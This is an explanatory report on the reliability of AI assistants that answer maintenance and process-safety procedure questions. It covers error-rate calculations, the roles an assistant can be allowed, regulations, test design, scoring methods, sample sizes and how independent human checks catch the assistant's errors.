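Suppose that workers at a company ask an assistant 10,000 questions a year. All the percentages here are assumptions.

| Stage | Assumed share | Number left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | – | 10,000 |
| The assistant misreads the procedure | 2% | 200 |
| The misreading concerns a critical item | 10% | 20 |
| The worker doesn't notice | 40% | 8 |
| A later check misses the error | 20% | 1.6 |

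An assistant that is right 98 percent of the time would therefore leave 1.6 undetected critical errors a year across the company. If these errors occur at random, there is about an 80 percent chance of at least one in any year.

The calculation multiplies the inputs together, so halving any one of them halves the result. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The next table varies one input at a time over a range that seems possible and holds the others fixed.

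| Input | Range | Undetected critical errors per year | Field data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 0.5–7% | 0.4–5.6 | None, only software tests |
| Critical items | 5–30% | 0.8–4.8 | None, but a company could count them in its logs |
| Unnoticed by the worker | 10–90% | 0.4–3.6 | None |
| Missed by a later check | 2–100% | 0.16–8 | None for errors that came from an assistant |

The upper figure for misreading comes from the Cessna manual test, where the search left the right page out of its top five results for about 7 percent of questions. The true rate could be higher, because a model can fail in other ways too. The nearest evidence on unnoticed errors comes from medicine, where clinicians working without help missed about half the omissions in AI-written summaries.

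The later check makes the most difference because its range is the widest, and the upper end is realistic, since the windscreen on flight 5390 had no later check. An average miss rate of 20 percent can be misleading. Suppose a tenth of the critical tasks have no check, and the checks on the rest miss 11 percent of errors. The average is still about 20 percent, but half of the undetected errors come from the unchecked tenth. Adding a good test to those few tasks would reduce the total more than a modest improvement in the assistant.

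The multiplication also assumes that each stage works equally well on any error that reaches it. But the errors a worker overlooks are probably the most plausible ones, and an inspector may overlook them for the same reason. If the later check missed half of them instead of a fifth, the result would be 4 a year. It would be higher still if the inspector relied on the assistant's answer.

An undetected critical error may not cause an accident right away, or at all. The short windscreen bolts held for four years, and the Beech flew nine times. The AAIB mentions two analyses of industrial accidents that found 400 to 600 near misses for each serious accident. If one in 500 undetected errors led to a serious accident, this company would have one about every 300 years. This estimate is very rough because the ratio comes from a different kind of event. At that rate, 300 such companies would together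 have about one serious accident a year, and almost all of them could truthfully report that their assistant had never caused one.

### Compared with a worker who has no assistant

An assistant shouldn't be blamed for 1.6 errors a year if the same workers would have made 3 without it. People caused all three accidents without using an assistant, and inspections after two of them found many more faults. When owners of Beech 1900 aircraft checked the elevator controls, 40 of the 296 reports described an aircraft that failed the check. More detailed checks produced 227 reports, and in at least nine cases the elevators on both sides had too little nose-down travel. Wear or stretched cables may have caused some of these faults, but probably not all of them.

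After the windscreen accident, checks on One-Elevens at British Airways and another airline found 148 short bolts on four aircraft. Two of the other airline's four aircraft failed. None of these figures is an error rate per question, so they can't replace the 2 percent in the calculation. But they make it hard to argue that an assistant must be nearly perfect to be useful.

The manager at Birmingham might have disregarded a correct answer from an assistant. He told investigators that finding the right numbers in the parts catalogue would have taken too much time, and an assistant that replied "A211-8D" within seconds would have removed that excuse. But the stores supervisor had already told him that the windscreen took A211-8D bolts, and he preferred to match the ones he had removed. The next night he changed a windscreen on another aircraft, noticed that it had A211-8D bolts, and decided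 that the two aircraft must have been built to different standards.

To compare the two fairly, a company would need to know how often errors occur and how often they go unnoticed in each case. If workers without an assistant misread 3 percent of the same questions and everything else stayed the same, they would leave 2.4 undetected critical errors a year, so the assistant would prevent 0.8. But if workers question an assistant's answers less than their own reading, and overlook 60 percent of its errors instead of 40, the assistant's total also rises to 2.4 and it has no benefit. Nobody has measured either percentage on real jobs.

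The manager's choice of thin bolts affected only one aircraft, as British Airways found when it inspected the rest of its One-Elevens. An assistant that misreads a catalogue page may give the same wrong number to everyone who asks, so one misreading could affect a whole fleet before the first part fails. However, if the company logs questions and answers, it can find every aircraft on which a technician received that number. It would have no such record of bolts that technicians matched by eye.

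## Approving an assistant: permitted tasks and tests

Before workers use an AI assistant, a company has to decide which tasks the assistant may do and find out whether it does them reliably. The two steps are linked because some tasks are much easier to test than others. The evidence consists of software tests, one laboratory study with licensed technicians and the text of regulations. Nobody has compared companies that approved assistants in different ways, so any advice on designing a test is inferred from recorded failures.

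### Pointing, quoting, restating and advising

Suppose a worker wants to open the caustic pump, but its pressure gauge is broken. The procedure requires a gauge reading before anyone loosens a bolt but has no instruction for a broken gauge. If the worker asks whether the job can go ahead, an assistant could respond in four ways, listed here from least to most risky.

| Role | Response to this question | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
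|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Opens the approved procedure at the gauge step | The worker reads the approved text | It may open the wrong procedure |
| Quoting | Shows the gauge steps and the warning word for word | The worker gets the exact text without turning pages | It may leave out a line that matters |
| Restating | Writes that the gauge must read zero before the bolts come loose | The answer fits the question and can use simpler English | It may drop, reorder or soften a requirement |
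| Advising beyond the procedure | Suggests another way to find out whether the casing is under pressure | It can help when the procedure doesn't cover the situation | There is no approved text to check it against |

An assistant that points the worker to a page saves only search time, and the worker can still misread the page. An assistant that quotes the page also saves some reading. Software can compare the quote with the page character by character, but someone still has to check that the assistant chose all the lines that matter.

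There is a good case for letting the assistant restate procedures, despite the many errors it could make. A technician who struggles with English may understand a plain answer better than the manual page. If the approved assistant offers only page links, some workers may photograph the page and ask a chatbot on their phone, which nobody has tested on the company's procedures. This is a guess, but technicians who keep black books already find their own sources when the official one is awkward to use.

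An assistant's advice beyond the procedure would be most valuable when something goes wrong in a running plant at night and no engineer answers the phone. Giving such advice is also the hardest task to approve, because only an expert can judge the advice, and experts may disagree. Most companies would do better to have the assistant help the worker write a clear question for the engineer.

An assistant can easily slip from restating a procedure into giving advice. "The gauge is broken, so stop and tell the supervisor" sounds like a restatement, but the procedure mentions the supervisor only for a reading above zero. The advice is sensible here, but an assistant that fills gaps this way will sometimes fill one badly. A test should therefore record every instruction that isn't in the procedure, including the sensible ones.

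A company can allow an assistant different roles for different tasks. Where a misreading could kill someone and nothing would reveal it in time, it seems sensible to let the assistant only point to passages or quote them in full. Letting it restate them is easier to justify where errors are harmless or obvious. Software should enforce these limits, because a model may not follow instructions to stay within them. Phi-3-small had instructions not to invent information, but it still made up a meaning for the abbreviation MSLB.

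### An aircraft task search that can't write steps

Jo (2026), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, describes an assistant that software restricts to pointing. (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul.) It works alongside the certified viewer, the approved program in which technicians read the manual:

1. The system indexes each task by its title and its place in the manual, such as "Landing Gear → Brake System → Gear Brake → Removal". It leaves out the steps, which change more often than the titles.
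2. The technician types a request, and semantic search picks the 50 closest tasks.
3. A language model receives the request and the 50 titles, and returns only a list of numbers that puts the tasks in order. If the reply isn't a valid list, the system keeps the search's own order.
4. The technician looks through the top results and opens the right task in the certified viewer.

The model that ranks the tasks never sees a step, so it can't leave one out or change it.

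The preview is less secure because it shows technicians a copy of the task that a different AI model has transcribed from the manual's pages, which they can read before opening the viewer. On a sample of Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 manuals, an average of 1.85 percent of the characters were wrong. Many of these errors may be harmless, such as a missing space, but a wrong digit in a torque value would not stand out. Showing a picture of the original page would avoid this risk.

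To test the search, Jo had GPT-4o write 49,643 requests for 8,229 tasks in Boeing 737 maintenance and fault-finding manuals. Many of the requests contained deliberate typing errors.

| Method | Right task ranked first | Right task in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 46.79% | 73.06% |
| Semantic search | 60.65% | 85.34% |
| Semantic search, then ranking by Qwen3 4B | 72.58% | 91.02% |
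| Semantic search, then ranking by Llama 3.3 70B | 79.24% | 91.64% |

The paper's headline accuracy of more than 90 percent counts a search as correct if the right task appears anywhere in the top five results. The best model ranked the wrong task first in about one search in five, and the right task was missing from the top five in about one in 12. Jo argues that the top five is the fairer measure because technicians routinely compare five to ten similar tasks. But a technician who comes to trust the ranking may open only the first result. Jo's conclusion that small models are good enough holds only for the top five, since Qwen3 4B put the right task first almost 7 percentage points less often than Llama.

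The language model, Llama, helped most when requests contained typing errors. On requests about the maintenance manual, these errors cut keyword search's top-five score from 87.57 to 63.38 percent, but Llama's fell only from 91.75 to 88.96 percent.

Ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline then tried the system in a laboratory. Each searched for ten tasks in English and again in Korean, although the manual was only in English. The right task was in the top five results for 86.3 percent of the 197 searches and in the top ten for 90.9 percent. Jo presents the top-ten figure as confirmation of the 91.64 percent in the software test, which was a top-five figure.

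A search took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that finding a task at work takes them 6.35 minutes and took 15.41 minutes early in their careers, so Jo calculates savings of 95 and 98 percent. The true saving is probably smaller, because the researchers gave the technicians the official title of each task and asked them to reword it. The technicians therefore recognised the right result as soon as they saw it. On a real job, they would first have to work out which task they needed.

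Some searches failed because the request was too short. One technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove" to find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal", where L2 means the second door on the left. In the software test, the search also performed poorly on tasks with almost the same title but different steps, such as cleaning a part at different stages of maintenance. An index of titles can't distinguish these tasks, and the system has no information about the aircraft's configuration. However, a technician who opens the wrong task in the viewer can read its full text before starting work.

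### Legal duties in aviation and chemical plants

Paragraph (a) of *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the basic US rule for aircraft work. Anyone who does maintenance must use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or maintenance instructions, or other methods acceptable to the head of the FAA. They must also use any special equipment the manufacturer recommends, or an acceptable equivalent.

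Jo writes that regulations require technicians to read the certified manual itself, even if a generated version means the same thing. Jo cites only 43.13(a), which governs the methods technicians use, not where they read about them. A correct restatement therefore doesn't seem to break the rule, although an airline's own policies may be stricter.

When an assistant restates the manual incorrectly, the person doing the work is still responsible for using the current method. A technician who follows an outdated torque value from an assistant has not done so, even if it was reasonable to trust the answer. Advice that goes beyond the manual is even riskier, because a method can sound sensible without being acceptable to the FAA.

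eCFR's *§ 1910.119 Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* places the main duty on the employer in US plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The employer must write operating procedures, make them readily accessible to workers, and certify every year that they are current and accurate. Before changing the process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers before the changed part of the process starts up.

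An assistant that opens the right procedure arguably makes it more accessible. But if operators work from the assistant's restatements of it, they are in effect using procedures that nobody has certified, or could certify in advance, because the assistant writes a new answer each time. It is debatable whether introducing an assistant counts as a change under this rule, but it would be prudent to treat it as one.

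Rules about AI itself are less settled. FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's own employees and contractors, though people could mistake it for a rule for mechanics. Its stated cancellation date was 23 March 2026. US and European aviation regulators put great emphasis on AI at a joint conference in 2026, according to ARSA's *the hotline* (2026), a newsletter for aircraft repair companies. American officials praised AI's potential for air traffic control and rulemaking, but the newsletter's account of the conference includes no mention of a rule about mechanics' use of assistants.

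The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. The agency also invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a new issue of its AI concept paper. In September, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described EASA as still moving towards requirements for specific areas. These proposals indicate what European regulators are likely to expect, but they are not yet binding.

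The EU's AI Act is already law, but its rules are still changing. The EU Council gave final approval to simplified rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), a blog post from the research project THEMIS 5.0, reports that new rules apply from 2 December 2026. The Act's strictest requirements are for high-risk systems. An assistant that advises operators during an emergency is more likely to count as high-risk than one that only searches a manual, but a company would need legal advice on its own system.

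### Designing the test

A good test uses a random sample of workers' real questions to measure how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, and a set of deliberately difficult cases to find out how it fails. The company should report the two results separately, because a failure rate that includes the difficult cases doesn't apply to ordinary work.

The company can collect real questions from supervisors, or from a trial in which only an expert sees the answers. It should keep the workers' spelling and shorthand, since "l2 ceiling pnl remove" is more realistic than a polished sentence based on the manual. Before seeing any answers, someone who knows the job should write down which pages apply and which facts a correct answer must include.

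The difficult cases can come from failures that researchers have already found. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Case | How to set it up | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Old revision | Put a superseded page with a different torque in the collection next to the current one | The current torque, with its revision |
| Look-alike part | Ask how to remove "the brake valve" on an aircraft that also has a brake shuttle valve | The task for the brake valve, or a question about which valve the worker means |
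| Missing page | Remove the page with the first half of a procedure | A statement that the procedure is incomplete |
| Leading question | Ask "It's 45, right?" when the manual gives 54, and separately ask what the torque is | 54 both times |
| No such procedure | Ask for the steps to adjust a cable when the manual has only a procedure for rigging the whole system | A statement that only the full procedure exists |
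| No answer in the documents | Ask for a wear limit that the manual doesn't give | A refusal, with no estimate |

An assistant that refused every question would pass the last case, so the company should also count how often the assistant refuses questions that the documents do answer. Workers will soon stop using an assistant that keeps refusing.

The test should use the complete system that workers will use, including the same documents and search settings. For each failure, the company should record whether the search missed the relevant page or the model misread it, because a better model won't fix a bad search. The company should also ask critical questions several times, since a model can answer the same question differently.

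The developers shouldn't see all the test questions in advance. If they adjust the assistant until it passes a particular set, the result is weak evidence of how it will handle other questions.

### Why similarity scores mislead

Ha and colleagues scored the Cessna assistant's answers with BERTScore, which measures their similarity to reference answers. Like semantic search, BERTScore represents words as numbers. It finds the closest match in the assistant's answer for each word in the reference answer, and the average of these matches is the recall, R. It then matches each word in the assistant's answer to the reference answer in the same way to get the precision, P. The final score is 2PR / (P + R).

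The study includes four example answers with their scores:

| Question | Score | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which figure shows a notch in the door's weatherstrip? | 0.8986 | It gave the figure number but not the section, and the manual has a "Figure 201" in every chapter |
| How do you tow the aircraft without a tow bar? | 0.8783 | It included the method in the reference, along with advice about pushing on the struts |
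| Which note applies to two-piece nozzles? | 0.8698 | It left out the part of the reference about not mixing components from different nozzles |
| What is the torque range for half-inch steel tubing? | 0.8661 | It was correct |

The correct torque answer got the lowest score of the four. If a company set the pass mark at 0.868, it would reject this answer and accept the incomplete one about the nozzles.

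The torque answer probably lost marks for adding helpful detail. The reference was only "450 to 500 inch-pounds", while the assistant also repeated the question and named the table and column. Most of these extra words have no close match in the reference, so they lower the precision. The nozzle answer repeated most of its reference, and even the reference words it left out, such as "components" and "nozzles", could match similar words in the answer. This explanation is an inference, because the study doesn't give precision and recall separately.

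A similarity score also treats the words that matter most to a technician much like any others. Changing one digit in a long answer, or deleting the word "not", leaves almost every other word the same, so the score barely changes. Such scores could still help detect changes in an assistant's answers after an update, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether an answer is safe.

### Checking each fact against the source

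A better method is to divide an answer into separate facts and check each one against the approved text. Agarwal and colleagues did this automatically in 2024. In their example, an assistant described a nuclear plant's circulating water system in one sentence, which the software split into three claims:

- The system is a component of a nuclear power plant.
- It is the heat sink for the main steam turbine, meaning that it carries away the turbine's waste heat.
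- It is also the heat sink for related equipment.

A second program compared these claims with facts from the source and accepted any claim that the source was at least 50 percent likely to support. It accepted two of the three claims, so the answer scored 67 percent. The rejected claim was presumably the one about related equipment, because the source passage mentioned the turbine but not that equipment.

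The source also stated that the plant had designed the system to limit harm to the Delaware River. The assistant left this out, but the omission didn't lower the score. For a procedure, the check therefore has to confirm that the page supports every claim in the answer and that the answer includes every necessary step, condition and warning on the page.

The software agreed with a person's judgement on 87 percent of the facts in a test with only five answers. If its errors were independent, an answer with ten facts would have about a 75 percent chance of at least one wrong verdict. Newer models should do better, but a company still needs to measure its own checker against experts. Comparing numbers, units and part numbers exactly with the page is more reliable than asking a model whether two sentences agree.

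A test at Idaho National Laboratory shows why accuracy and completeness should be scored separately. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems draft a section of a safety document for a reactor test building. The errors are relevant even though the systems were not answering a worker's question. The building's leak limit was 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it correctly, but a Microsoft tool that used the older GPT-4o wrote 10,500, which would allow nearly twice as much leakage.

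GPT-5.2 received full marks for factual correctness even though its draft didn't mention the reactor protection system, which shuts down the reactor when conditions become dangerous. It lost marks for the omission under a different heading.

### When a test needs experts

Nuclear safety analysts also reviewed a full chapter written by the Microsoft tool. The chapter referred to emergency cooling and boric acid control, which other types of reactor use but this design did not. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the building can only hold reactors of up to 20 megawatts. These statements would sound reasonable to someone who knew a little about reactors. The analysts still estimated that the draft would halve the time needed to write the document. However, they would have time to correct a draft, whereas a technician may act on an answer within minutes.

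In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for choosing between automatic and human checks at each stage of a system's life. They recommend matching the effort to the risk. In one of their examples, experts have to classify the records of 52 historic research reactors before software can check them, because the records predate standard categories. The framework doesn't specify which tests to use or what score is good enough.

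For a procedure assistant, experts need to write the list of required facts, because software can't reliably tell which lines on a page are critical. They should also review every answer about a task with a high risk of hidden, serious harm, and any answer that goes beyond the procedure. For other answers, it may be enough to review those the software rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. The company needs that sample to estimate how many errors the software misses.

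### How many tests are enough?

If an assistant gives a wrong answer with probability p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant with a 3 percent error rate would make no errors in 100 tests with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So a company that finds no errors in 100 tests can't, by the usual statistical standard, rule out an error rate of about 3 percent.

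A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of tests.

| Tests without an error | Highest error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the error rate is below 0.1 percent, a company needs about 3,000 tests with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 tests in total. It should choose the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

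The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what workers ask, so 3,000 versions of the same 30 questions would not be enough. Jo's 49,643 requests covered 8,229 tasks, or about six requests per task, and the technicians' 197 searches covered only ten tasks. The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every wrong answer. If the checker misses half of them, finding no errors in 3,000 tests shows only that the error rate is below about 0.2 percent.

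A low overall error rate can also hide a higher rate on critical tasks. If a tenth of the questions are critical, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 300 critical ones. Even if the assistant answers all 300 correctly, its error rate on critical questions could still be 1 percent. If a company's workers ask 1,000 critical questions a year, that rate would mean ten wrong answers a year before anyone catches them. It is better to test critical tasks separately, with enough questions to support a conclusion about them.

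At the Cessna study's price, generating 3,000 test answers would cost about $27. If an expert spent five minutes on each answer, checking them all would take 250 hours.

An assistant that only points users to the right task is easier to test. Each of Jo's requests had one known correct task, so software could mark almost 50,000 results without an expert reading any of them. A restated answer needs every fact checked, and advice beyond the procedure needs an expert's judgement. Showing that an assistant is safe enough therefore takes more work in riskier roles.

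The acceptable error rate also depends on the assistant's role. Jo's search left the right task out of the top five about 8 percent of the time, far above 0.1 percent. That may be tolerable, since the technician can usually see that none of the titles fit and search again. But it would be unacceptable for an assistant to restate 8 percent of critical procedures incorrectly.

### When to test again

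A new model needs the full test again, because it may make different errors even if it is better on average. The old model's 3,000 successful tests can't establish how reliable the new one is. Companies can't always avoid retesting by keeping the old model. Sinha Roy and colleagues finished their report in February 2026, and the US government cloud service they used was due to withdraw GPT-4o on 31 March. A company should therefore ask its supplier whether the model can change without notice and, if not, how much notice it will get.

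After a manual revision, the expected answers may be out of date, so someone has to update them before rerunning the test. It makes sense to concentrate on the changed pages and ask questions whose old and new answers differ. If the assistant still gives the old torque value, the superseded page may still be in the index. Jo's system needs less re-indexing because it searches only titles, but the previews still have to match the new text.

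Even a small change to the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each question) can have side effects. For example, an instruction to keep answers short might make the assistant omit warnings. After any change to the prompt, the company should retest the assistant on at least the difficult cases, the critical tasks and every question it has previously got wrong.

Search settings need the same care, even when the model and documents stay the same. Sinha Roy and colleagues varied how closely a passage had to match the request before the tool would use it. With a low threshold, the text included plausible features of nuclear plants in general that had no clear basis in the documents. With the strictest threshold, it left out details such as the wind and snow loads the building must withstand. They compared the drafts by reading them and produced only one at most settings,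 so some of the variation may be random.

Boring and colleagues suggest that a minor update to a well-tested model may need only a limited set of tests. That seems reasonable for an assistant that only points to pages, but less so for one that restates critical procedures, because nobody can tell from a supplier's description of an update whether the model will still include every warning. Boring and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring after deployment. A simple way to do this is to ask the assistant the same questions every week and have someone investigate any answer that changes.

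## Checking the answer before and after the work

A worker can check an AI assistant's answer against the document before starting, check each step during the job, and check the machine afterwards. The table lists eight checks in the order a worker would reach them. The times are rough guesses for one critical instruction. The errors each check would catch are inferred from how misreadings arise, because nobody seems to have traced an assistant's errors through real jobs.

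| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the machine and revision | An instruction for another version, or an old one | A bad restatement of the right instruction | 1–5 minutes |
| Open the cited page | The wrong task, or invented steps | A superseded page that looks normal | Under a minute with a link |
| Read the critical value and warnings there | Wrong numbers, lost limits, late or missing warnings | An error in the page itself | 1–3 minutes |
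| Read back to a colleague | A misheard or misread value | An error in the text that both people use | Seconds per step |
| Mark each step when done | Forgotten steps | A wrong value in a completed step | Seconds per step |
| Stop if the answer and source disagree | Whatever the other checks turned up | Anything nobody noticed | Minutes to hours |
| Have a second person inspect | Visible faults in the work | Hidden faults, and errors the inspector shares | 5–10 minutes |
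| Run a functional test | Faults that stop the machine working properly | Weak joints that hold at first, and injuries during the job | Minutes to hours |

### Machine, page and value

Confirming the machine and revision comes first because the later checks depend on it. If the page covers a different serial number, carefully reading the torque from it will only make the worker more confident in the wrong value. Little direct evidence supports this check.

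Many workers may not open the cited page, even though it is easy to do. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated that nuclear maintenance staff fail to use an available written procedure 30 percent of the time. The 1980 handbook is the draft of NUREG/CR-1278, a US government handbook on human error that analysts still use. The estimate is a judgement based on visits to several plants, with a range of 5 to 90 percent, so it supports little more than advising against the assumption that people open the page.

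At one of those plants, management docked the pay of technicians who ignored the written steps. The technicians still only glanced at them, and the open page often didn't list the work they were doing. The problem eased only after the plant rewrote its procedures with fewer words. Improving the procedures may therefore be a better way to get workers to open them than threatening punishment.

A worker who has just read "45" in an answer expects to find 45 when looking up the critical value in the table. Swain and Guttmann describe how checkers who expect correct work often miss an error in plain view. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, describe a simulator study of computerised procedures for the AP1000, a modern reactor. The operators always verified the steps themselves, whatever the system showed, but still missed some of its wrong indications. Such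 errors may be hardest to spot when the display agrees with what the operator expects.

How much of the source the worker reads also affects which errors they catch. On the caustic pump, someone who read only the limits and warnings would find the missing gauge reading and the late warning, but could miss the added instruction to close the drain. When a procedure is short and dangerous, like that one, the worker should read all of it.

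### Read-backs, ticks and stopping

In a read-back, one person reads an instruction aloud and the other repeats it or carries it out. This is a good way to catch "fifteen" misheard as "fifty". But Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume that the reader misses half of the other person's errors, because the reader's part is mostly passive.

If the worker says aloud what the assistant advised while the reader checks it against the manual, the reader should notice a wrong value immediately. This takes no longer than an ordinary read-back. Two people working only from the assistant's answer will repeat any misreading in it to each other.

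Marking steps as they are done guards mainly against lapses. It can also expose a step that the assistant dropped, but only if the worker ticks off the approved procedure, where that step would be left unticked. A list written by the assistant would not include the step, so the worker could tick every box without noticing the omission.

People often do several steps and then tick them all at once. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of using a checklist improperly at 50 percent, and some reviewers of the draft thought that was optimistic. Software could require a tick before showing the next step, but in the AP1000 study, some operators struggled to remember which step they were on when the automatic place-keeping failed.

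These checks help only if the worker stops when the answer and the page differ. The handbook has an example of how easily people carry on. A technician sets up test equipment wrongly and uses it to calibrate three instruments that need no adjustment. The first appears to need a small one, so the technician makes it. Swain and Guttmann judge that the technician becomes suspicious 90 percent of the time when the second appears to need the same adjustment, but that someone who accepts the second will also accept the third. If the first adjustment is surprisingly large, they expect the technician to become suspicious at that point 90 percent of the time.

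These are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that small discrepancies are the ones people explain away. A worker who reads 45 in the answer and then finds 54 in the manual may decide that the assistant had a newer revision. Fernandes and colleagues also report signs that operators at French reactors with partly automated procedures accepted the system's recommendation when in doubt. The approved page should therefore take precedence over the answer, and the worker should ask a person about any difference that remains unexplained.

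In a running plant, the operator also needs to know in advance how to hold the process in a safe state while waiting for an answer.

### What second checks miss

Companies tend to rely heavily on a second signature to catch errors. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a routine checker misses 10 percent of errors with a written checklist and 20 percent without one. They estimated that a one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice, misses 5 percent, and that a hands-on check that includes taking a measurement misses 1 percent.

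The estimates for checkers in nuclear plants were extrapolated from experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, because no data on the plant checkers were available. The factory inspectors found between 30 and 90 percent of defects, so the 20 percent miss rate in the base calculation of undetected critical errors is near the optimistic end of those results. Inspectors also tended to find a smaller share of defects when 1 percent of items or fewer were defective, so people who check an assistant's work may miss a larger share of its errors as it improves.

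Adding more inspectors has limited value. In one experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45 percent of the defects, and the next two found about 15 percent more each. Later inspections found much less, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing new. These inspectors were experienced, knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so routine checks could well do worse.

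A check can also be recorded as done when nobody actually did it. At an assembly plant that Swain and Guttmann visited, an inspector was supposed to look up the torque in his own procedures and then watch the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead he asked the assembler for the required torque. The assembler then tightened the fastener while looking at the inspector, who eventually said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this inspection caught 90 percent of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of 10. The same problem arises when an inspector asks a technician for the torque and the technician repeats the AI assistant's figure.

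The largest body of direct evidence is from hospitals, where two nurses often check a dose. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Where the hospital required a double check, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors, according to Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026). Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check or maybe let me not* gives a likely reason. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, only about 1 percent got an independent one. In most of the others, one nurse gave the other nurse information that could influence the check.

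The study is therefore strong evidence that required checks are rarely independent. It observed only about 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well they work. Nurses may also have taken more care over the riskier doses, which could hide a benefit of independent checks.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) gives a more favourable result. It tested nurses in a simulated emergency with planted medication errors. Pairs who double-checked found more errors than nurses who checked alone, but still missed many. In one set of results, the detection rates were 33 percent for pairs and 9 percent for nurses working alone.

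Each double check in Westbrook and colleagues' study took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, checking the 1,000 critical questions in the base calculation would take about 107 hours a year. If the check missed 20 percent of errors, it would stop 6.4 of the 8 errors that reached it, or one error for every 17 hours of checking. That much time seems reasonable for an error that could bring down an aircraft, but it would be hard to justify for one that affects only a reading light.

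Workers may take less care when they know someone will check their work. Swain and Guttmann argue that this would cancel the benefit of checking only if it let through more errors than the checker catches, and they knew of no such case in nuclear work. The base calculation supports them as long as the check is independent. Even if workers stopped noticing any of the assistant's critical errors, a check that missed 20 percent would leave 4 a year, compared with 8 if the workers stayed careful and there was no check. Loss of care matters more when the check is weak. If the checker misses 60 percent, the benefit disappears when the share of errors workers overlook rises from 40 to 67 percent.

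### How dependence weakens a check

Two checks are dependent if a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely. Suppose an inspector working independently misses a share *k* of errors. NUREG/CR-1278, the handbook for the THERP method, has five formulas for the share the inspector misses when the first person has already made the error. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) presents them in this form. The last column gives possible cases with an assistant, and the level assigned to each is a matter of judgement.

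| Dependence | Share missed | If *k* is 20% | Errors left per year | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 20% | 1.6 | A functional test with limits from the manual |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 24% | 1.9 | A colleague looks up the value without seeing the answer |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 31% | 2.5 | A colleague sees the answer and then opens the manual |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 60% | 4.8 | A colleague inspects the work with the answer in hand |
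| Complete | 1 | 100% | 8 | A colleague asks the same assistant and accepts its reply |

At moderate dependence, for example, the calculation is (1 + 6 × 0.2) / 7 = 0.31, and 31 percent of the 8 errors that reach the check is about 2.5. The formulas amount to assuming that the inspector repeats the error in a fixed share of cases (one in 20, one in 7 or one in 2) and works independently in the rest.

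Skill can't make up for high dependence. With high dependence, even a perfect inspector, with *k* equal to zero, would miss half of the errors and leave 4 a year, while an ordinary independent inspector would leave only 1.6. A company that has to choose should therefore keep the assistant's answer from the inspector rather than hire a more senior inspector.

Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the numbers in its formulas, yet analysts have used them for more than four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the shares from data, using student operators on a nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent, all higher than the handbook's share for moderate dependence. But each estimate relies on only one or two people who failed both actions, and the same person performed both actions in each pair,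 so the results are weak evidence about inspectors. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model for analyzing how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second.

The handbook's guidance on what creates dependence is probably more useful than the exact values. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people involved have similar training and status. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a person checking their own tax return. Adding a column of figures from top to bottom a second time is a highly dependent check, while adding it from bottom to top is much less dependent. Rechecking the arithmetic the next day is essentially independent. But a person who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form is likely to misunderstand it the same way again. Misreading a procedure is more like misunderstanding that instruction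 than making an arithmetic error, so asking the assistant again the next day is unlikely to help.

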